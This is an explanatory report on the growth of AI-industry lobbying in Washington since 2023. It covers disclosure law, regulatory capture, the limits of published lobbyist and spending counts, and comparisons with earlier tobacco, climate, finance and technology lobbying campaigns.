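# The rise in AI lobbying in Washington since 2023, compared with earlier industry campaigns

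## How lobbying is disclosed in Washington and what regulatory capture means

Lobbying is communication with public officials or their staff by companies, charities and other groups that want to shape policy. Reported lobbying on artificial intelligence (AI) in Washington has multiplied since 2022. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). (K Street is the traditional home of the city's lobbying firms.) Many commentators infer from such figures that the industry has captured AI policy. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the figures record and what "capture" means.

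### Who has to register

The figures come from reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007. Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, must register with two officers of Congress, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, and file reports every quarter. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains to filers how the two offices interpret the Act, but it lacks the force of law.

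A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only after making more than one "lobbying contact". A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a covered official on the client's behalf about legislation, regulation or certain other federal business. Two phone calls to two officials on the same day meet this requirement. All members of Congress and their staff are covered officials. In the executive branch, only some officials are covered: the President and Vice President, the staff of the Executive Office, cabinet secretaries and other officials on the top pay scale, generals and admirals, and the political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Career civil servants who draft rules usually aren't covered.

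The person must also spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Research and planning count toward the 20 percent if the person intends them for use in contacts. The Clerk of the House describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One speaks to officials but spends only 15 percent of that work on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but speaks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns.

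Small operations are exempt. The dollar thresholds follow inflation, with an adjustment every four years, and the current ones date from January 2025. Above them, registration is due within 45 days. An organisation with lobbyists on its own payroll and a firm that lobbies for hire then file in different ways:

| | Organisation with in-house lobbyists | Outside lobbying firm |
|---|---|---|
| Registration threshold, per quarter | More than $16,000 in lobbying expenses | More than $3,500 in lobbying income from a client |
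| Quarterly reports | One, with itself as the client | One for each client |
| Sum reported | All its lobbying expenses | Its lobbying income from that client |
| Lobbyists named | Its own employees | The firm's employees |

A company that uses both kinds of lobbyist therefore appears as a client in several reports each quarter, sometimes under slightly different names, and anyone counting clients has to merge these entries. Someone who lobbies for five clients appears in reports for all five, and counts as one lobbyist but five lobbyist–client pairs. When a trade association hires lobbyists, the client is the association, not its member companies, so a company's interests can also appear in the record under the association's name.

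### A quarterly report from an AI lab

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its lobbying report for January to March 2026 on 20 April (Anthropic, 2026). It reported lobbying expenses of $1,560,000, a good-faith estimate that filers round to the nearest $10,000. It chose three codes from the official list of general issue areas: computer industry, science and technology, and defence. Under each code, it described the specific issues in its own words, listed the bodies its lobbyists had contacted (the House, the Senate and the White House Office) and named the same seven employees as its lobbyists. Three of the seven were new, so Anthropic also had to disclose the relevant government posts they had held in the previous 20 years. One had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

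The issues in the free text include export controls, "distillation" (training one AI model on the output of another), energy infrastructure, military procurement, children's safety online and the budget of the Census Bureau. The entries under "computer industry" and "science and technology" are identical, so a tally of entries would count the same lobbying twice.

The report doesn't show what Anthropic wanted, and the form has no field for a position. For instance, the report lists the AI OVERWATCH Act and notes that the lobbying concerned export controls and model distillation, which would fit a supporter of the bill as well as an opponent. Some filers disclose even less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 covers $890,000 of expenses and four lobbyists, but its full description under the copyright code is "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The Clerk of the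 House asks for bill numbers wherever the lobbying concerned a bill, and for enough detail that a reader can identify the issue from the report alone.

The list of issue areas has no code for AI. The computer industry code is an obvious choice for an AI lab, but it also covers unrelated lobbying, and AI lobbying extends well beyond it. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 listed AI under seven codes, adding health, consumer safety, energy and labour to the earlier three. So researchers who want to count AI lobbying search the free text for "artificial intelligence" and related words.

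The results of that method depend on the word list, and it counts a passing mention the same as a main concern. A hospital group that names AI among twenty issues counts as one AI client, as does OpenAI. A search will also miss a filer who writes only "data centers" or a bill's title, unless those terms are on the list. Nor does a match show that the client was trying to shape regulation, which limits its use as evidence of capture. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, found that some of the organisations hiring AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026 wanted to sell AI tools to federal agencies, and that others mainly wanted to know what was coming.

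### Adding up the money

Filers report one sum for the quarter and do not divide it by issue. This hardly matters for an AI lab, since nearly everything it lobbies on involves AI, but it matters a great deal for a company with many other interests. Microsoft, for example, spent nearly $2.4 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko, but outsiders cannot tell from its report how much of that went to AI. It is therefore easy to calculate from the reports how much companies that lobby on AI spend in total, but not how much they spend on AI lobbying.

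Adding lobbying figures together can also count the same money twice. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total, and those firms report the same fees as income. The client's figure should therefore be larger than the firms' figures, as the Clerk of the House points out. Oprysko put Anthropic's payments to outside firms at $490,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Under the rule, Anthropic's total of $1,560,000 already includes that money, which leaves about $1,070,000 for its own staff and other costs. Adding the two published figures would give $2,050,000, nearly a third too much.

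Adding up the totals reported by companies and trade associations also double-counts the share of membership dues spent on lobbying. A registered company must include that share in its own total, and the association reports its lobbying expenses as well. Adding up lobbying firms' fees is the right way to total a client's spending only if the client has no in-house lobbyists, because it then files no report of its own and the firms' reports are the only record of what it paid.

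Two correctly calculated totals may still cover different things. On the form, Anthropic used Method A, which follows the LDA's own definitions. Companies and non-profits can choose definitions from tax law instead. The tax definitions include lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns aimed at the public, but they cover fewer officials in the executive branch. A filer who uses them cannot subtract the state and grassroots costs, so the same activity can produce a larger total at one company than at another.

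Within these limits, the reports seem fairly accurate. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check a random sample every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports above $5,000, and the work of every named lobbyist for 80 percent. About 22 percent of reports may have omitted a lobbyist's past government job. GAO is not required to look for people who failed to register, or to check whether registrants reported all of their lobbying.

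### What the law leaves out

A good deal of the work that shapes policy is legal but never appears in disclosure reports. A former official can design a company's strategy and leave the phone calls to others without being named in the reports. Bloomberg Government, which ranks lobbying firms by revenue, warns that its figures omit advisers who avoid the lobbyist label. Chief executives also rarely meet the 20 percent test. A company that is already registered must still count the cost of a chief executive's trip to lobby a covered official and fees to advisers who support its lobbying, but its reports include only the spending, not the names of these people.

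The LDA's definitions exclude lobbying in state capitals and advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, although the cost of planning such an advertising campaign can count if the plan also serves federal lobbying. They also exclude funding for a university or think tank, unless the funder intends the research for use in contacts with officials. The Act exempts formal comments to an agency that has asked the public for views, and testimony before a congressional committee, but these exemptions do less harm because comments and testimony are normally public.

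Election spending is regulated separately from lobbying, and the sums are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. This money does not count as lobbying spending, although registered lobbyists and their employers do report certain political contributions twice a year on a different form.

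The reports therefore understate the industry's total spending on shaping policy. Totals based on keyword searches overstate how much of the registered lobbying is about AI, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, firms want to use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitute products and fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then controlled entry to the airline business. It had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

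A few firms with a lot to gain will organise to get such favours, while the cost is spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone resists. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that legislators should write fewer rules for new technology, since the largest technology companies are likely to shape whatever rules emerge. Many people who cite AI lobbying totals as evidence of capture want stronger rules instead. The theory can support either position, which is a reason to ask for further evidence when someone alleges capture in a particular case.

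Stigler's account makes capture the normal condition of regulation, but a rule can benefit an industry and still serve the public. Food-safety rules, for example, can help food companies by reassuring customers and also protect those customers, so a benefit to industry does not by itself prove capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard. Whoever alleges capture has to define the public interest in the matter, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry intended this shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

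Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement. They also include "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules instead of using them against competitors. Stigler was mostly concerned with protection from rivals, so the concept of corrosive capture is useful in a field where companies often lobby against proposed rules.

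A lobbying report is thin evidence by this standard. It shows that a company lobbied, and usually on what subject, but not what the company asked for, whether officials agreed or whether the public lost by it. OpenAI's contacts with Congress about copyright in late 2025 were lobbying regardless of what Congress did afterwards, but they were influence only if something changed as a result, which is much harder to trace. Garlick (2026), in *Behind closed doors*, notes that lobbying is linked to important policy outcomes but that political scientists know little about how it influences legislation.

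Influence can also be benign. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* that lobbying serves a firm's private interests but also gives officials information about costs and benefits that only the firm has. Suppose an engineer from an AI lab shows a committee that its draft definition of AI would cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the committee rewrites the definition. The lab has influenced the committee, and the public has probably gained. Now suppose that good evidence supports a mandatory safety test for powerful models, but the largest labs, wanting to avoid the expense, persuade the committee to drop it. That would be capture, provided the labs' efforts changed the committee's mind.

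## The growth in AI clients, lobbyists and spending since 2022

Most counts of AI lobbying come from two organisations. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in US politics, counts the clients that report AI lobbying. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, counted both clients and lobbyists for *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) and again for *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). Public Citizen found that AI lobbying was roughly flat until 2022, and both organisations found that it rose steeply from 2023. The size of the increase they found depends on the keywords they used and what they counted.

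| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients (OpenSecrets) | 158 | 451 | 648 | – |
| Clients (Public Citizen, 2024 report) | 272 | 566 | – | – |
| Clients (Public Citizen, 2026 report) | just over 300 | – | – | over 1,000 |
| AI lobbyists (Public Citizen, 2026 report) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| All federal lobbyists (OpenSecrets) | 12,663 | 12,913 | 13,028 | 13,699 |
| AI lobbyists as a share of all | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |

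### Clients

OpenSecrets counts AI lobbying clients by searching disclosure reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The count rose by 185 percent, from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, as Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) and many other outlets reported. Later versions of the OpenSecrets data put the 2023 figure at 460 and then at 458. Much of the increase took place during 2023. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* gives 129 clients for the first quarter, 235 for the second and 323 for the third.

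Of the 451 clients, 334 had never lobbied on AI before, according to a *TIME* article on the same data. This means at most 117 had carried over from 2022, so at least 41 of that year's 158 clients had stopped mentioning AI. Some turnover is to be expected because the count includes clients that mentioned AI only in passing.

Cheng and Tanglis used a broader set of search terms, including "autonomous vehicles" and "facial recognition", and found 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023. This 108 percent rise is smaller than the one OpenSecrets found, but the number of additional clients is almost the same, at 293 for OpenSecrets and 294 for Public Citizen. The percentages differ because the broader search starts from a larger base, which includes clients who were lobbying on self-driving cars before chatbots became popular.

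The most quoted growth rate for 2024 is wrong. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* described the change from 458 clients to 648 as a 141 percent increase, and posts such as mr-branding's *Why Are AI Giants Betting Big on Washington* (2025) repeated the mistake. The increase is 41 percent, because 648 is 141 percent of 458.

Part-year counts have also led people to underestimate growth. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in September 2024 that the number of clients had grown only slightly, from 460 to 462, but it compared an unfinished year with a complete one. Comparing the same half of each year is safer. The Financial Times counted more than 500 organisations in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the first half of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge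 of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. This suggests that growth paused in early 2025.

Growth over the whole period is still large by any of these methods. Tanglis and O'Grady, who added data centres to Public Citizen's keywords and merged subsidiaries with their parent companies, found that the number of clients more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. OpenSecrets, using a narrower search, found that the number had already quadrupled by 2024.

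### Lobbyists

The number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 2,136 in 2023 (Cheng and Tanglis) to 3,570 in 2025, and the number of lobbyist–client pairs rose from 3,410 to 6,110. Public Citizen's headline figures make the growth look much smaller because they count different things. The figure it announced in 2024, more than 3,400 lobbyists, was the number of pairs in 2023, while the figure it announced in 2026, more than 3,500, was the number of people in 2025.

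The 2026 report calculates both measures in the same way for 2022 and 2025. The number of people rose by 168 percent, from 1,332 to 3,570, and the number of lobbyist-client pairs by 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110. Pairs grew faster because the average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady reasonably prefer pairs as a gauge of activity, since a count of people stays the same when a lobbyist takes on more clients. But the count of people is the more cautious measure, because a lobbyist who goes from one client to five does not have five times as many hours to work.

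The new keywords explain little of the rise. For 2023, the only year for which both reports give the number of people, the wider search found 2,210 lobbyists rather than 2,136. In 2025, 90 percent of the AI lobbyists matched because their lobbying reports mentioned AI itself. Growth in the number of lobbyists slowed from 66 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025.

By then, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists had reported lobbying on AI at least once that year. Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that if AI were an official issue area, it would rank fourth by number of lobbyists, behind the federal budget, taxes and health. They warn, however, that a keyword search and an official category are not directly comparable.

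Growth in the total number of federal lobbyists can account for less than half of the rise in AI lobbyists between 2022 and 2025. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the total rose by only 1,036. Even if every additional lobbyist worked on AI, the other 1,202, or 54 percent of the rise, correspond to a fall in the number of lobbyists who did not report AI, from 11,331 to 10,129.

From 2023 through 2025, the number of AI lobbyists grew by 1,202 more than the total number of lobbyists, which means AI work spread mostly through a workforce of roughly the existing size. The totals do not track individuals, and new lobbyists replace those who retire, so 1,202 is not a count of existing lobbyists who took up AI work. Nearly all of the spread happened in 2023 and 2024, when the number of AI lobbyists rose by 1,769 and the whole profession grew by 365. In 2025 the profession grew more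 than the number of AI lobbyists, by 671 compared with 469.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, remarked on the rebranding of lobbyists as AI lobbyists in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy attributed the change to client demand. In finance, health care, transport and other industries, Hoefer said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), "everyone suddenly has to take a position on AI". Relabelled lobbying can still matter, since a hospital lobbyist who adds AI to an existing list of subjects may press hard on it. But it is weak evidence that many new lobbyists are working for the AI industry.

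### Who the clients are

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85 percent of lobbyist–client pairs in 2023 and 82 percent in 2025. Universities, unions and advocacy groups made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main general business lobby, had the most AI lobbyists in both years, with 81 in 2023 and 91 in 2025. Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51) and Amazon (48) followed it in 2025. The top 31 clients that year, each with at least 28 lobbyists, also included Walmart, Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI had 18 lobbyists in 2024, up from three in 2023, according to a newsletter from OpenSecrets.

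Most AI lobbying comes from outside the software industry. Cheng and Tanglis classed 99 of the 566 clients they counted as technology companies, which accounted for 20 percent of the lobbyist-client pairs. For 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady used a standard stock-market classification and found 200 software and services companies with 1,448 pairs. They report this as 30 percent of AI lobbyists, but it is roughly 30 percent of the corporate pairs and 24 percent of all 6,110 pairs.

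The classification also understates the role of technology companies, because it puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment. Adding that whole group, which also includes News Corp and Spotify, brings the share to 38 percent of the corporate pairs. Financial services had 382 pairs, including 42 for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in technology. The defence industry had 259. The corporate clients therefore include more than the AI industry, and they do not all want the same thing. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies for stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That sum rivalled Nvidia's, and both are counted as AI lobbying.

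Data centres are the fastest-growing part of AI lobbying. The number of lobbyists who mentioned them rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because Tanglis and O'Grady left out entries such as "energy infrastructure", which may or may not refer to data centres. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

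### How much money goes to AI lobbying

The largest figure cited for AI lobbying is $957 million, for 2023. OpenSecrets calculated it by adding up all federal lobbying spending, on any issue, by every organisation that reported lobbying on AI that year. Tech Newsday described it as money spent "on issues including technology and AI", which is true but easy to misread. The total includes all lobbying spending by the American Civil Liberties Union, for example, which spent $760,000 in the first nine months of 2023 and lobbied on six AI bills among many other matters. The five largest technology companies together spent $55.5 million in those nine months. At that rate they would account for about 8 percent of the $957 million, and their spending also covered antitrust, tax and many other issues.

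Bloomberg Government's narrower estimate put AI-related fees to lobbying firms at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This is consistent with its earlier figure of almost $92 million for the first three quarters. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that earned $2.43 million of that amount, cited the earlier figure on its website.

The two totals cover different years and different kinds of spending, so the difference between them does not show a trend. No published total gives the actual amount spent on AI lobbying. The $957 million is far too high. The $130 million leaves out companies' own lobbyists, a serious omission when a company such as Anthropic spends most of its lobbying money in-house. It also cannot isolate AI perfectly, because lobbying firms do not divide their fees by issue either.

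Oprysko also reported Bloomberg Government's figure for the first quarter of 2026, which was more than $53 million in AI-related fees, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed record of $37.2 million at the end of that year. Bloomberg Government must have changed its data or method in between, so the 36 percent increase is a better guide to growth than the apparent one-quarter jump from $37.2 million to $53 million.

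### What the AI labs spend

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lobbying is nearly all about AI, reported these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | nearly $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from TechCrunch, and those for 2025 from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2025 and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled, OpenAI's nearly doubled, and Google's and Microsoft's stayed about the same, according to a Financial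 Times story summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Percentages from the early years exaggerate the growth. OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, so its $260,000 for that year covers a single quarter. The $1.76 million it spent in 2024 was almost seven times that amount, but only 69 percent more than the $1.04 million it would have spent in 2023 at the same rate over a full year. Its spending grew by almost exactly the same percentage in 2025.

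*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gave the first combined figure for the third quarter of 2026. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. These numbers do not match the companies' own reports. A 23 percent rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures that total $4.42 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI.

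POGO most likely counted fees to outside lobbying firms twice. Double counting could plausibly explain a gap of about $1.7 million for three companies, since Anthropic alone paid such firms $490,000 in the first quarter. A similar problem may affect the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which put Anthropic's spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million, while the annual totals in the table add up to about $4.1 million by the end of 2025.

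If the companies were hiring more outside firms, double counting would distort the trend in spending as well as the level. POGO's percentages imply spending of about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. The companies' own totals add up to about $3.8 million: $920,000 for OpenAI and $1.9 million for Nvidia, both from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and $1 million for Anthropic. From then until the second quarter of 2026, spending rose by about 31 percent by POGO's count but 16 percent by the companies' totals. If those totals then grew by POGO's 23 percent, they reached about $5.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, though that estimate may be too high.

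The AI labs still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, more than four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly less than that in the first six months of the year. But Meta's spending has barely changed from the same quarter of 2025, when it was $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's totals also cover lobbying on privacy, encryption and children's safety online.

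## Earlier lobbying surges by tobacco, fossil fuel, finance and technology companies

Critics of the AI industry often describe its lobbying as a repeat of earlier campaigns, but they cite different ones. Mike Tanglis of Public Citizen, quoted by Moore, compares it with lobbying by Wall Street and Silicon Valley, whose lobbyists said the public could not understand their business and should let the industries regulate themselves. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules on political money, names oil and drug companies as predecessors. It also argues that AI donors are closely following the cryptocurrency industry's recent model of election spending.

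The link to cryptocurrency is the most concrete because some of the same people run both industries' election campaigns, though this does not link their lobbying campaigns. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the two heads of the AI super PAC Leading the Future, is also a spokesperson for the cryptocurrency super PACs.

Campaign Legal Center also claims that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". The record of four earlier surges is more mixed. Industries often stopped bills they disliked but had less success in winning policies they wanted, and one of the largest surges ended in defeat.

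### Tobacco

The campaign that made tobacco the standard comparison began in 1953–54, four decades before the LDA. Historians know it mainly from internal documents that the companies had to release in lawsuits. Disclosure reports cover a later fight, in 1997 and 1998. The companies had negotiated a deal to pay $368 billion if Congress limited their legal liability. Senator John McCain's bill raised the price to $516 billion and set no cap on liability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. The companies turned against the bill and spent $40 million on advertisements attacking it.

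Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco's Lobbying Expenses Hit $35.5 Million* (1998) reported that the number of tobacco lobbyists rose from 122 in 1996 to 208 in 1997, while spending rose by only 23 percent. In the first half of 1997, the industry had 186 lobbyists and spent $15.8 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco's Lobbying Expenses Reach $15.8 Million*. In the first half of 1998, it had 192 lobbyists and spent $43.3 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco Lobbying Costs $81,000 Per Member of Congress* (1998). Spending had risen by 174 percent and the number of lobbyists by 3 percent, so counting lobbyists, the usual measure of AI lobbying, would have missed nearly all of the 1998 surge.

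Tobacco companies spent $67.4 million on federal lobbying in 1998, or 4.7 percent of the $1.42 billion total, according to California Healthline's *Insurance, Tobacco Lead Spending Barrage*. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris accounted for more than 70 percent of the industry's spending.

The McCain bill died in a Senate filibuster on 17 June 1998 with 57 senators in support, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called this the industry's biggest victory over public health policy. But the companies never got the liability protection they had asked Congress for, and in November they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. With the bill gone, they cut their lobbying. *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries* (Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols, 2024) found that tobacco lobbying fell from over $110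 million in 1998 to just over $35 million in 1999, in 2020 dollars.

### Fossil fuels and the climate bills

The closest precedent for the AI lobbying counts is a tally of climate lobbyists by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit investigative newsroom. It searched disclosure reports from 2008, the first year of mandatory electronic filing, for "climate", "global warming" and terms associated with the Senate's main climate bill. It found more than 770 clients and an estimated 2,340 lobbyists, about 15 percent of all lobbyists in Washington. The number of climate lobbyists had more than quadrupled in five years.

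The count had the same weakness as the AI counts, because more than 95 percent of these lobbyists also worked on other issues for their clients. To estimate spending on climate lobbying, the newsroom counted the full $23.5 million spent by clients whose lobbying teams worked only on climate and assumed that the other teams spent 10 percent of their time on it. The total was over $90 million, most of which depends on that assumption.

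Climate lobbying had also spread across the economy. In 2003 about 150 clients lobbied on climate, and 70 percent of them were energy companies or heavy industry. By 2008 the clients included unions, universities, banks that hoped to trade emission permits, and cities that wanted a share of the revenue. Chelsea Maxwell, a former Senate aide, thought the number had grown because climate had become a major issue that touched energy, tax and national security. It rose to about 1,150 by June 2009, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

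In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. The economist Kyle Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Such totals depend on how researchers divide companies' spending between bills. The bill never came to a vote in the Senate.

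In a 2019 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying had contributed to this failure. They needed to know which companies expected to gain from the bill without relying on the companies' own statements, so they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass and the price of a bet reflected the chance they gave it. If a company's shares tended to fall when that chance rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company. The size of the fall indicated how much. If a ten-point rise in the chance of passage took 1 percent off the share price, certain passage would take off about 10 percent.

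The researchers then compared these expected gains and losses with lobbying records. Companies on both sides had lobbied heavily. General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the biggest spenders that stood to gain, while Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford stood to lose (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). The two sides spent similar amounts, but the expected losers' lobbying had more effect. Each extra dollar also had less effect than the one before, according to emLab's project page, *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*.

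Meng and Rode used these results in a model in which companies compete to change a bill's chances. They estimated that all the lobbying together lowered the chance of enactment by 13 percentage points. An earlier estimate put the worldwide cost of losing the bill at $467 billion. Thirteen percent of that is about $60 billion, their main figure for the expected climate damage.

This is unusually direct evidence that lobbying can change the fate of a bill, but it depends on the model and on how well bettors and investors judged the bill. The method also measures gains and losses only for publicly traded companies. Even if the 13-point estimate is right, other causes may have contributed. Meng mentions President Obama's decision to put health care first, the rise of the Tea Party movement, and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority. Meng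 and Rode could not determine why the losers lobbied more effectively. Their result suggests that equal spending on both sides of an AI bill would not necessarily cancel out.

An industry can also get much of what it wants without a surge. The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade group, spent roughly $4 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode U.S. Climate Policy* (2025). That year the Trump administration lifted a pause on gas exports and planned a wide expansion of offshore drilling. The group had sought both, but its lobbying may not have caused either decision, since the administration was already friendly to the industry.

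### Finance

Mortgage lenders were lobbying well before the 2008 financial crisis. "A Fistful of Dollars" (2012), by the economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, compared lenders' lobbying with their loans. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold more of their loans to investors and expanded faster. In areas where these lenders' business grew fastest, more borrowers later fell behind on their payments. Lobbying on unrelated issues did not show the same pattern. The lenders may have lobbied to keep rules loose so that they could take these risks, but the study does not show that their lobbying changed any particular rule.

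The financial crisis led to the Dodd–Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. In 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, more than 850 clients hired over 3,000 lobbyists to work on the reform, according to the Center for Public Integrity. That may have been roughly a quarter of all registered lobbyists, whom Time counted at more than 11,000, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same period. The Center for Public Integrity also found that more than half of the lobbyists working on the reform, 1,556, had previously worked in Congress or the executive branch.

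Their clients spent at least $1.3 billion on lobbying across all issues in those five quarters. Experts consulted by the Center for Public Integrity (2010) thought it safe to say that several hundred million dollars of this had gone to financial reform itself. OpenSecrets' $957 million for AI lobbying in 2023 also includes spending on other issues. It is somewhat smaller than the $1.04 billion a year that the finance figure implies, even before adjusting for inflation.

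The Dodd-Frank Act passed in July 2010 because public anger at the banks had limited what their lobbyists could achieve. But Congress had left much of the detail to regulators, so the banks kept lobbying. By mid-2013 the agencies had written only 38 percent of the 398 rules the Act required, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2013). Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks’ three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) counted meetings about the Act at three agencies. Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan together attended 429, while the 20 most active pro-reform groups combined attended 287.

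Financial companies' spending didn't fall away after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, as tobacco companies' spending had after their earlier campaign. Financial companies spent more than $1.4 billion to influence Washington in 2013 and 2014, a faster rate than during the fight over the Act, according to Americans for Financial Reform (2015), a coalition that wanted stricter rules. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the Act's strictest requirements, which reversed part of the industry's 2010 defeat. Lobbying disclosures can omit the industry's meetings with career officials.

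### Technology

Large technology companies came late to lobbying, and antitrust cases were a major reason they began to lobby more. The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Computer companies' lobbying spending grew by an average of 42 percent a year in 1998 and 1999, to $50.4 million. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to break up Microsoft, which was the main reason the company stayed intact. The Justice Department then settled the case under a new president.

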